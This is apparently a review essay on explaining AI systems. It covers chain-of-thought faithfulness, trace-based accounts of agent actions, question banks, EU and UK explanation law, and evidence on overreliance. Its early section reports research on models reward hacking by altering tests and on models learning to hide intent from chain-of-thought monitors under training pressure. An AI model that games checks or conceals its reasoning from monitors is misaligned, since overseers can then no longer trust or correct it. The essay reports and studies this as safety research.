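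Sometimes a model clearly doesn't get its answer from the reasoning it writes down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes maths problems in which a model makes an error in one step and still reaches the right answer, without writing down a correction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

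The same paper cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This makes sense because a model can do only so much calculation before producing the next word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An agent may depend on its notes to compare twelve fares with different baggage fees, but not to choose between two fares.

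*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) makes the much more sceptical claim that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning, only text produced after or alongside the calculations that produce the answer. That seems too strong, given evidence in the same paper that models rely more on their written steps when a problem needs more computation or when they have been trained in reasoning. This evidence also suggests that model size matters less to faithfulness than task difficulty and the kind of training, although Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that larger models seemed less faithful.

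### Training that changes what the model writes

Written reasoning can reveal a great deal even when it is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that one of OpenAI's reasoning models often stated outright that it intended to subvert a task, and how. The model was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent that must make a program pass its tests might alter the tests. A second language model with a simple prompt could catch much of the reward hacking by reading the first model's reasoning.

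*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* recounts that when researchers penalised models for writing such things, under heavy pressure the agents learned to hide their intent and kept hacking.

Google tries to keep its models' reasoning useful for spotting misbehaviour. Its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a policy of not training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, and of not using the monitors' output as a training signal.

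A developer can still let written reasoning affect the reward by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function, and also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the grading models could see the reasoning too. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. So exposing reasoning to a grader doesn't always do visible damage. The effect probably depends on what the grader rewards, and a direct penalty for admitting to reward hacking is about the worst case.

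A model may also be able to hide its reasoning without any such accident. Mowshowitz interprets the Argon results as showing that the model's reasoning is readable by default, but that it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, with some loss of performance on hard tasks. One would expect this loss if hard tasks force the model to use its notes.

Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) taught a model to acknowledge when hints influenced it, then trained it on tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers.

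| Preparation before the reward training | Acknowledged hints afterwards | Responses with undetected reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to acknowledge hints | Up to 94% | 6% |
| None | 10% | 88% |
| Taught to resist hints | 1% | 99% |

These figures suggest that nearly every response followed the hint in all three cases. The preparation made this behaviour visible, which is what someone reading an explanation needs, but didn't improve it. The hints were simple, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. It is less clear whether a model taught this way would also report influences that nobody planted.

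### Asking the agent afterwards

When the passenger asks the agent why it booked the ticket, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a plausible continuation. It has no separate memory of the calculations behind its choice. If the system has kept the earlier reasoning and the search results, the model can consult them, as another model or a person could. Otherwise, it has to guess. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for explaining agents, warns that fluent explanations like these may not reflect how the model produced its output, and that the model may invent details.

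Researchers can use the hint test here too, by planting a hint, letting the agent act and then asking for its reasons. They can also test the reason it gives. If the agent says it chose the $160 flight because it was the cheapest, they can rerun the task with a cheaper flight in the results. An agent that still books the $160 flight had some other reason. The test can disprove the agent's explanation but can't confirm it, because an agent that switches to the cheaper flight may have had other reasons it didn't mention.

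People can check an agent's claims about what it did against its log, without rerunning anything. If the agent says "I checked the refund terms", the log shows whether it did. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the matching action and result, so that people can easily see any difference between what the agent said and what it did.

Asking does let a person follow up on whatever confused her. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the explanation then depends on how the conversation went. Two passengers with the same ticket could ask slightly different questions and get different reasons, which makes such explanations hard to compare or reproduce.

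### Building an account from the execution trace

Vineis and colleagues leave the agent out of it and work only from the log. Their method splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check separately. For the flight these include that it leaves in the morning, that it costs under $200 and that the ticket is refundable. At each step, the method then records three things about each requirement:

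- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled;
- whether anything the agent wrote, such as a note or the input to a tool, supports it (internal evidence);
- whether anything the environment returned, such as a search result, supports it (external evidence).

A language model proposes these entries and must cite the part of the log that supports each one. A conventional program discards entries whose citations fail its checks, then assigns a label by fixed rules. The answers to three yes-or-no questions determine which of eight labels applies. The examples in the last column apply the labels to the refund requirement.

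| Acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The fare page lists a refund, the agent notes this and books |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | The agent notes that the fare is refundable, with no page to show it, and books |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | The fare page lists a refund and the agent books without comment |
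| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Nothing mentions a refund and the agent books |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Nothing mentions a refund and the agent keeps looking |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent notes that the fare is refundable, then searches as if it hadn't |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The fare page lists a refund but the agent keeps looking |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | The page lists a refund, the agent notes it and still keeps looking |

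Suppose the search results gave a departure time of 9:10 and a price of $160, but no refund terms. The agent wrote "$160 is within the budget" and made the booking. The price requirement is fully grounded, because both the results and the agent's note support it. The morning requirement is externally grounded, because only the results support it. The refund requirement is ungrounded, because the agent booked as if it were met, but nothing in the log supports that.

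A language model then turns the labelled report into prose, using only what the report contains. The passenger might read that the agent found a morning flight within her budget, and that it booked the flight as refundable although the log contains no evidence about refunds. This is probably a better answer than the agent would give her if she asked it, and she can see from it which step went wrong.

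The label "ungrounded" would be the same even if the ticket had turned out to be refundable, because Vineis and colleagues explicitly don't judge whether the agent's answer is right. By their definitions, it would also be the same if the fare page had said "non-refundable" and the agent had booked anyway, since the page would still not support the requirement. The label doesn't distinguish these cases, though a passenger would surely want to know which had happened.

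The "self grounded" label is more worrying. If the agent had written "this airline's fares are refundable" from memory, the method would count its behaviour as consistent with the evidence. An unchecked note is hardly better for the passenger than no note, so anyone using these reports for purchases should probably treat "self grounded" as a warning too.

### How accurate the reports were

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. Three agents each attempted the same 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and two of them also attempted 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several texts. For 32 of the traces, a person read the log and wrote a reference report. The researchers compared each reference report with the method's report and with one that the same language model produced when given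 only the trace and the format to fill in.

The score is the share of entries in the reference report that are correct in the generated report. The method averaged 0.816 and direct prompting averaged 0.061. Nearly three-quarters of the directly prompted reports scored zero, while none of the method's reports did.

That gap is so large partly because the scoring is very strict. An entry counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong, including the label, the change since the last step or the pointer to the evidence. If each entry had five independent parts, a report that got 57 percent of the parts right would score about 0.06. The directly prompted reports were poor, but a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94 percent of their content was false.

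The method also did worse on some logs than on others. It averaged 0.904 for an agent that alternates reasoning with tool use, but 0.644 for a set of published traces that mostly record an agent's internal reasoning and don't show its tool calls explicitly.

People also rated the prose explanations, and judged 97 percent of those from the full method satisfactory overall, compared with 31 percent of those a language model wrote directly from the trace. They thought 73 percent of the explanations written directly from the trace covered the essential information, but judged 46 percent of them unfaithful to the trace. Evidently, an explanation can seem complete to a reader and still misreport what the agent did.

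In another comparison, the same prose-writing step worked from the directly prompted reports. The results were mostly faithful to those reports and nearly as well written, but raters thought only 48 percent covered the essential information, compared with 94 percent for the full method. Most of the benefit therefore comes from building the report carefully, since instructing the writer to stick to a bad report doesn't help much.

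These results have several limitations. The researchers tested their own method, and the reference reports follow that method's format, which may favour it. The references built by people cover only 12 different questions. All the tasks were question answering, where a requirement is usually easy to state and a mistake does little harm, so nobody yet knows how the method handles bookings or payments. The explainer was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and a stronger one might do much better when prompted directly. For 99 of the 548 traces, Flash-Lite produced no usable explanation in 20 attempts, in some cases because the trace was too long for it to process.

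The method also misses any step that the system didn't log. If the agent had checked the refund terms through a tool that kept no record, the report would still label the booking ungrounded. Zhu and colleagues say that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or of messages between agents. Even a complete log of actions would show that the agent skipped the check, but not why it did.

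### Feature attribution compared with trace analysis

Chaduvula and colleagues asked whether feature attribution could do this job instead. They first confirmed that it was stable on an ordinary task, deciding whether a job advert was for an IT role. When they altered the data slightly, the ranking of important words stayed much the same with a simple word-based classifier (a rank correlation of 0.86) and less so with a small neural network (0.61).

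They then examined agents on two benchmarks, one with 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, and the other with 33 tasks on the open web. GPT-5 read each trace, without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem. These included choosing the wrong tool, departing from the user's intent and losing track of the current state, for instance by acting on a booking the agent had already changed.

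On the airline tasks, losing track of the state was the clearest sign of failure. It was flagged in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs with this flag and 73.5 percent of runs without it, a relative drop of 49 percent. Invalid tool calls, by contrast, were more common in successful runs (45 percent) than in failed ones (32 percent), perhaps because agents recovered from them.

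For attribution, the researchers trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and calculated Shapley values for it. Intent, state tracking and tool calls ranked as the most important. This ranking helps a developer decide what to fix first across many runs. It doesn't show a particular customer which step of her booking went wrong, but the flags can, because they come from her own trace.

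The conclusion is probably right, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The Shapley values explain the model that predicts success, not the agent. The six flags for each run don't record when anything happened, so no attribution method could have used them to find the faulty step. In the trace analysis, no person checked that GPT-5 had flagged the right problems. The samples are also small. The main finding compares flagged airline runs with the rest, and the published rates imply 6 successes in 16 flagged runs and 25 in the other 34. That makes 31 successes, although the paper counts 28. On the web tasks, agents succeeded only twice, so it means little that wrong tool choices appeared only in failed runs.

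Zhu and colleagues give a more basic reason why attribution is poorly suited to agents. Shapley values require the output for every subset of the inputs, but an agent's parts can't replace each other. For example, the part that makes bookings can't work without the part that reads the search results. The calculation would still be possible if every incomplete agent were scored as a failure, but if an agent had three parts and needed all of them, each would get exactly a third of the credit, whatever it did.

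They also describe how an error at one step can affect later ones. An agent might misread a date, base a plan on it two steps later, choose the wrong tool after that and fail only at the end. An accurate explanation of the final step would miss the cause. Explanations of separate parts are also hard to combine, because one may be a heat map over pixels and another a list of tool calls.

### What users need to know about roles, sources and uncertainty

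Agents often divide a task among several smaller agents. One might search for flights, another check the choice and a third make the booking, while the passenger sees a single assistant. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) argues that as agents take over more of the work, people need less routine interaction with them but more explanation, and it proposes three kinds of explanation.

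Action-process explanations describe what the system did, in what order and with which tools, and which agent did each part. Jang and Sundar suggest labelling each agent's role, because different roles call for different checks. If an agent has gathered information from websites, the user should look at its sources. If it has drafted a letter in her name, she should check that the letter reflects what she meant.

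Uncertainty explanations cover what information the system lacks, what it has assumed and which sources it relied on. The passenger would have found "I assumed this fare was refundable because the search results didn't list refund terms" far more useful than a stated confidence of 90 percent, which may be badly calibrated. Assumptions matter more in a long task because later steps build on them.

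Coordination explanations describe how agents divided the work, whether they used independent sources and how they settled disagreements. People may trust a result more because several agents agreed on it, or because one of them has a title such as "fare specialist". But if the agent checking a fare read only the searching agent's summary, its approval provides no further evidence about the refund terms. Zhu and colleagues would add explanations of memory, because current tools rarely show which stored information an agent retrieved or ignored, or whether it was out of date.

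Much of this is more useful before the agent acts. If the agent had shown the passenger a plan to search, compare prices and book, she could have noticed that it didn't include checking the refund terms. Jang and Sundar also want users to be able to correct an agent partway through. They complain that ChatGPT's agent mode showed too many small steps for anyone to review, and that a user who spotted a problem could only pause the agent or take over the browser.

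Their position paper reports no experiment, and they accept that giving all three kinds of explanation at once could overwhelm people. They propose letting users choose what they see and when. That may suit someone who already knows what can go wrong, but the passenger would have had to think of refund terms before she could ask for them. A sensible default would be to interrupt her only when the agent is about to do something costly based on an ungrounded requirement. Chaduvula and colleagues propose packaging every explanation with its evidence and the results of any checks, which would let her see the search results, and that the refund terms were missing, before she approved the booking.

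## Which explanation to give to whom

The passenger with the Lisbon ticket never asked about refund terms while the agent was working, because nothing had prompted her to think of them. Designers who ask people what an agent should explain face a similar problem, since people mostly ask for explanations they already know they could get.

### What people ask for

Lim and Dey measured this in *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), the study behind their list of question types. In the first experiment, 250 participants said what they would want to know, without seeing a list of options. Of these, 72.5 percent wanted more information, but far fewer asked a specific question:

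- 19.0 percent asked why the application had acted as it did.
- 8.2 percent asked why it had not done something else.
- 1.7 percent asked how certain it was.
- 0.5 percent asked what it would do if something were different.

In the second experiment, Lim and Dey showed 610 participants the types of explanation and asked which they would want. They wanted a much broader range, including types that hardly anyone had thought to request. They also wanted more explanation when the stakes were higher, which makes sense because a false alarm about someone's health is more serious than a badly timed reminder.

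Neither experiment measures need very well. The unprompted answers probably understate it because few people know that a program can report its certainty, and the prompted answers probably overstate it because asking for an explanation in a scenario takes no effort and nobody has to read it. Still, the gap between them is useful to designers. People will sometimes press a "why" button, but they will rarely ask an agent how certain it is, so the agent should show its certainty without being asked when it matters to the decision.

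(Designers who copy the paper's sample answers should check them first, because the answers for "how" and "why not" are in each other's rows.)

### How people explain things to each other

Miller's survey of philosophy and social science also covers what people expect of a good answer to a why-question. They expect it to explain why one thing happened rather than another, to select a few causes and to fit what the listener already knows.

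People often don't state the contrast they have in mind. A loan applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may be comparing the refusal with an approval, with her brother's loan from the same bank, or with the loan she got herself last year. The relevant fact might be her income in the first case, her brother's savings in the second and a new debt in the third. An agent that always compares a refusal with an approval will answer the wrong question for some applicants.

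When people explain an event, they select from its causes because the full list is too long. They tend to choose what was unusual or deliberate and leave out conditions that are always present. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read about a youth charged with assault after a fight at school. They read about both the youth and the circumstances of the fight, then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew only about one or the other. Participants changed their explanations to give each listener the causes they thought that listener had not heard about.

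Miller also concludes that people care less about probabilities than about causes. A student who asks why she got only 50 percent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about the same. She would be happier with a reason why most students did badly, and happier still with the reason for her own mark. Knowing how certain an agent is still helps a person decide whether to rely on its answer, but it is a poor explanation of why the agent gave that answer.

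These findings describe how people explain things to each other, so they are a better guide to what an applicant will accept than to what she should hear. If a bank marks down everyone from one district, the district is a normal part of its decisions, and an explainer who looks for unusual causes would leave it out. The applicant might find the explanation natural and never learn about the one factor she could have challenged.

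### From questions to requirements

A question bank is a list of questions people might ask about an AI system. Designers use it to find out what a particular system has to explain. Liao, Gruen and Miller (Sarah Miller, not the Miller of the survey) built a well-known one in *Questioning the AI* (2020). They started from the questions that existing techniques could answer, then revised the list through interviews with 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. The bank covers a system's data, output and performance, how it works in general, and the familiar questions of why, why not and what if. It also includes "how to be that" (what would change the result) and "how to still be this" (how much could change without affecting the result), the question that anchors answer.

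A later paper by Liao and colleagues, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), sets out how to use such a bank:

1. Ask users what they would want to know and why.
2. Group their questions by type and decide which matter most.
3. Match each type to techniques that can answer it.
4. Design the explanations, then test whether they answer the questions.

A loan officer who asks, "How often is it wrong about self-employed people?" is asking about performance and needs the error rate for self-employed applicants. The bank can provide that only if it records who is self-employed and whether they repay. A feature attribution method would not answer the question, although a team that began by choosing a technique might well have installed one. An applicant who asks what she should change needs a counterfactual limited to things she can change.

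The reasons users give in the first step are as important as their questions. An officer who asks "Why?" because she has to write a refusal letter needs a different explanation from one who asks because she suspects a mistake.

A question bank also gives people questions they would not have thought of, which Lim and Dey's results suggest is necessary. But this one is based on techniques for models that make predictions, so a team designing a booking agent would have to add questions such as "Which of my requirements did you check?"

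### Four recipients of one system

The same credit model may have to be explained to at least four kinds of people.

| Recipient | What she has to decide | What she needs | What she can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix | Errors grouped by type, the inputs behind individual mistakes, the training data | Simple wording |
| Operator, such as a loan officer | Whether to follow the model in this case | Main reasons, certainty, signs that the case is unlike those the model was built for | The model's inner workings |
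| Affected person, such as an applicant | Whether to correct, contest or reapply | The data about her, the main reasons, feasible changes, whom to contact | Average accuracy, unless it is poor for people like her |
| Auditor | Whether the bank may keep using the model | Behaviour across all applicants and groups, complete records, evidence that the explanations are faithful | Advice on getting a loan |

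The operator has the least time. An officer with 40 applications to review will not study a chart of 20 attributions for each, but she could act on a warning that the training data contains few applicants like this one. The developer has to follow up on that warning by finding out which cases are missing from the data.

The applicant and the auditor need different evidence even when both suspect discrimination. The applicant sees one decision, which may not show whether the model treats her group worse on average. The auditor can compare thousands of decisions, or change the recorded race on each file and run the model again. But the auditor may overlook a wrong entry that the applicant would spot immediately.

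Some people fit two rows of the table. The passenger is the booking agent's operator because she directs it, and she is also an affected person because she loses the money if it buys the wrong ticket. She needs the information for operators before the purchase and the information for affected people afterwards.

### Explanations under EU data-protection law

In the European Union, an applicant's strongest existing right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

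In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had to explain to a woman affected by an automated assessment. She had been refused a phone contract because the assessment rated her as a poor credit risk, and the company resisted explaining it, partly by citing trade secrets. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation. The company had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually used to reach the result, in enough detail for her to use her other rights, such as contesting the decision.

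Under the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she can see.

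### Explanations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a credit model to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

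| Article | Who must receive information | What they must be able to learn or do | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | People who oversee the system | Understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output | The same dates |
| 86 | People affected by certain decisions | Understand the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

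The official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions for use that cover a system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore requires transparency but no particular explanation technique.

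*Article 14*, which concerns the operator, requires providers to enable human overseers to detect anomalies and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that overseers must be able to decide when not to use the system. An officer can't do all of this with only a list of reasons for each output. She also needs to know where the system tends to fail and to have the authority to overrule it.

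Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Because the GDPR right covers automated decisions, Article 86 should matter most when a person at the bank makes the final decision with the model's help.

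The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections that contain Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page still gives its date as 2 August 2026. But the regulation also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether the right in Article 86 has any effect yet.

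A transitional rule in the same regulation weakens the right further. Most high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On a plain reading, a private bank that starts using a credit model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, so its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

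BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should apply to Article 86 too, because the Act uses the same word. It also wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. The argument about wording is persuasive, but BEUC is a campaigning organisation and its reading is not legally binding. The proposal about breaches seems optimistic, because a bank that has failed to oversee its model is unlikely to admit this in a refusal letter. A regulator is more likely to find out. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office can order companies to give access to the systems it supervises and explain them, and can fine companies that supply misleading information.

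### Six types of explanation in UK guidance

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. The guidance is not legally binding in itself, but it is much more specific than the AI Act about what to tell people. It describes six types of explanation:

- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
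- Responsibility: who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- Data: what data the organisation used, and how.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether the person was treated equitably.
- Safety and performance: how accurate, reliable and secure the system is.
- Impact: how the organisation considered the system's effects on people and society.

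Each type of explanation can cover the process, meaning how the organisation built and runs the system, or the outcome in one person's case. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it tests its model for bias every year (process) and that men and women who were otherwise similar to her got the same result (outcome).

Most techniques for explaining models help only with the rationale and some of the fairness evidence. An organisation has to supply the rest from its own records, including whom an applicant should contact, which no algorithm can work out from a model. The list is therefore a useful reminder for engineers, who can easily assume that the rationale is the whole explanation.

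The guidance tells organisations to choose among the six types according to the setting, the audience, the data, the urgency and the effect on the person. Citizens' juries held in Coventry and Manchester during the same project support this flexibility. Choosing between a more accurate system and one that could explain its decisions, jurors tended to favour accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. A stroke patient mainly wants the right treatment quickly, while a rejected job applicant may want to challenge the decision or do better next time.

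### Matching techniques to legal duties

To match techniques to the AI Act, Sovrano and colleagues first had a legal expert translate its articles into properties that an explanation should have. An explanation under Article 86 should cover one decision after it is made and be accurate, stable and short, but it need not be complete. An explanation under Articles 13 and 14 should be reasonably complete but need not be short. An explanation for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires should describe the whole system in detail before anyone uses it.

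They then removed techniques that did not fit, such as DiCE and Anchors, which explain single decisions and so did not qualify for Article 11. They scored the rest from their 1-to-5 ratings of each technique's properties, giving full weight to legally required properties, three-quarters to preferred ones and half to partly required ones. The formula averages these ratings within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and then averages the groups.

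For Article 86, SHAP gets 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, which here means brevity. Its overall score is 0.80, the highest of any technique. Anchors comes next with 0.68.

This order depends heavily on the researchers' own ratings. They gave SHAP 3 out of 5 for brevity, but SHAP assigns a number to every input, so a stricter judge could reasonably have given it 1. SHAP's overall score would then be 0.67, and Anchors would be first. The ranking did not change when Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way.

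The ranking also doesn't show that DiCE ties with the technique listed third. Both score 0.67 for Article 86 under the ranking's formula. DiCE loses most of its points for stability. But it explains how different data would have changed the result, and the Court of Justice suggested that such an explanation could be enough under the GDPR. A court that cared more about whether an applicant could use the explanation might put DiCE first.

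Even if the ratings were perfect, the scores could not show that a bank complies, because they describe techniques in general and compliance depends on the explanation an applicant receives. SHAP's result changes with the comparison group the bank chooses, and the bank can describe an accurate result badly. Article 86 also requires the bank to explain the AI system's role in the decision. If an officer made the final decision, neither SHAP nor DiCE can show how much weight she gave to the model's score.

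Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not prove compliance, and propose testing them with legal and technical experts in real cases. Little official material exists yet to test them against. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared.

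### A usable explanation or a complete one

The law calls for explanations that are short enough to understand and detailed enough to act on, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan applicant based on 20 facts about her. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with another $10,000 of income. This is accurate and easy to follow, so she looks for a better-paid job. But the model also counted an unpaid phone bill belonging to someone else with the same name, and without that entry it would have approved her at her current income.

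She needed the list of 20 facts. She could have read it in a minute, and she is the person most likely to notice that the phone bill isn't hers. A complete description of the model wouldn't have helped her much, because the bill would be hard to find among thousands of parameters. The Court has already rejected that sort of answer.

It therefore seems best to show people all the data used about them but only the main parts of the reasoning. People are good at checking even quite long lists of facts about themselves, but very few can follow how a model combines those facts. Two or three main reasons and some changes she could make will usually help an applicant more than a full account of the reasoning. There are exceptions, such as a fraud detector that might have to withhold some of the data it used because a list would show criminals what to avoid.

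Sovrano and colleagues suggest keeping a detailed analysis in the technical file and giving users simpler rules, so that any loss of detail is a deliberate choice that others can examine. This suits both the applicant and the auditor, but it lets the bank choose which reasons to give the applicant. If it refused her partly because of where she lives, its letter could mention only her income without stating anything false.

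Applicants can't detect this from their own letters, but an auditor could by comparing the reasons in a sample of letters with the full records. If the district affected hundreds of refusals and none of the letters mentioned it, the bank would have to explain why. The comparison is only possible if the bank stores the inputs, the model version and the explanation for each decision, so it has to start keeping those records before anyone complains.

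## What explanations do for people

An auditor with those records can check whether a bank's letters are honest, but not whether they help anyone. Researchers who study whether explanations help have measured four different outcomes, and they often treat one as evidence for another:

- Understanding: whether a person can work out what the system does, for example by predicting its decision on a new case.
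- Trust: how willing she is to depend on the system.
- Satisfaction: whether she likes the explanation and thinks it is enough.
- Decision quality: whether she makes better choices with the explanation than without it.

Suppose a model wrongly recommends approving a loan, and a loan officer reads a clear explanation of the recommendation. She may like the explanation, trust the model more and approve a loan that the applicant can't repay. A study that measured only her satisfaction would count this as a success, even though an explanation that lowered her trust would have been better for her.

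Trust is warranted to the extent that people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also counts letting an AI system make a decision it shouldn't make as overreliance.

### Why, why-not and what-if explanations

Lim, Dey and Avrahami mainly studied how explanations affect people's understanding of a system. In 2009 they ran two experiments, with 53 and 158 participants, to compare the four types of explanation that their algorithms produce for a decision tree. Participants saw examples of a system's inputs and outputs, with or without explanations, and then took a test on how the system worked.

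In the second experiment, accuracy on the test was 80.0 percent with "why" explanations, 74.2 percent with "why not" explanations and 61.7 percent with none. "What if" explanations gave no measurable benefit. "Why" explanations also made people trust the system more.

The exercise detector illustrates some possible reasons for these results. Its why explanation gives the conditions on both pace and temperature, but its why-not explanation gives only the one on temperature. Someone who reads the why-not explanation could conclude that a low temperature always means "not exercising", which is false for a fast runner. What-if explanations depend on the person choosing informative readings to try, and most single changes would not alter the wearer's report.

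The task was small and abstract. The detector has only four paths, so a person who has seen a why explanation for each of them has seen the entire program. Nobody could learn a credit model with hundreds of inputs this way. The participants also had no decisions to make and no bad advice to resist. The experiment is good evidence that why explanations help people learn a short set of rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they would help a loan officer approve the right loans.

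### What explanations add to a prediction

Researchers usually test whether explanations improve decisions by giving one group an AI system's prediction and another group the same prediction with an explanation. If they compared the second group with people who had no help, they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or the prediction.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that makes both comparisons by pooling the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people made the right choice in a classification task.

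| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person given the prediction and explanation would do better than a randomly chosen person without help about 64 percent of the time. An effect of 0.09 means that someone given both would do better than someone given only the prediction about 52.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

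Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, including how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out only the high-risk studies lowered the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero.

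The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The counterfactual figure is also hard to interpret because Haag grouped counterfactuals, which show what would change a prediction, with anchors, which show what is enough to keep it the same.

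An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, also found no significant benefit over predictions alone. Some explanations may still help, even though the average effect is close to zero. Results varied more than chance would explain, mostly because of five unusual results. Some of the groups that Haag counted as having only a prediction also saw a confidence score, which may have helped them and narrowed the gap. The meta-analysis also left out studies in which people received explanations after a task to help them with the next one.

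*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within a single decision by revealing the prediction and the explanation at different stages. It concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. This is consistent with Haag's results, but it gives little help to a designer who has to choose a form of support for a new task.

### When explanations increase overreliance

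Recent experiments suggest that explanations may fail to improve decisions because they make people follow an AI agent's advice more often, whether or not it is right.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions with explanations from a language model, written in several styles. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were the best at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People in the "extreme persuasion" condition took much longer to decide.

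People can follow more bad advice without becoming less accurate. Suppose an AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 70 | 8 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| With explanation | 73 | 11 | 73 + 9 = 82 |

In this invented example, the explanation leads people to follow three more pieces of right advice and three more of wrong advice, so the total number of correct decisions stays the same. But they follow 55 percent of the wrong advice instead of 40 percent. If the AI system were less accurate, or if following its wrong advice did more harm than following its right advice did good, the explanation would do harm overall.

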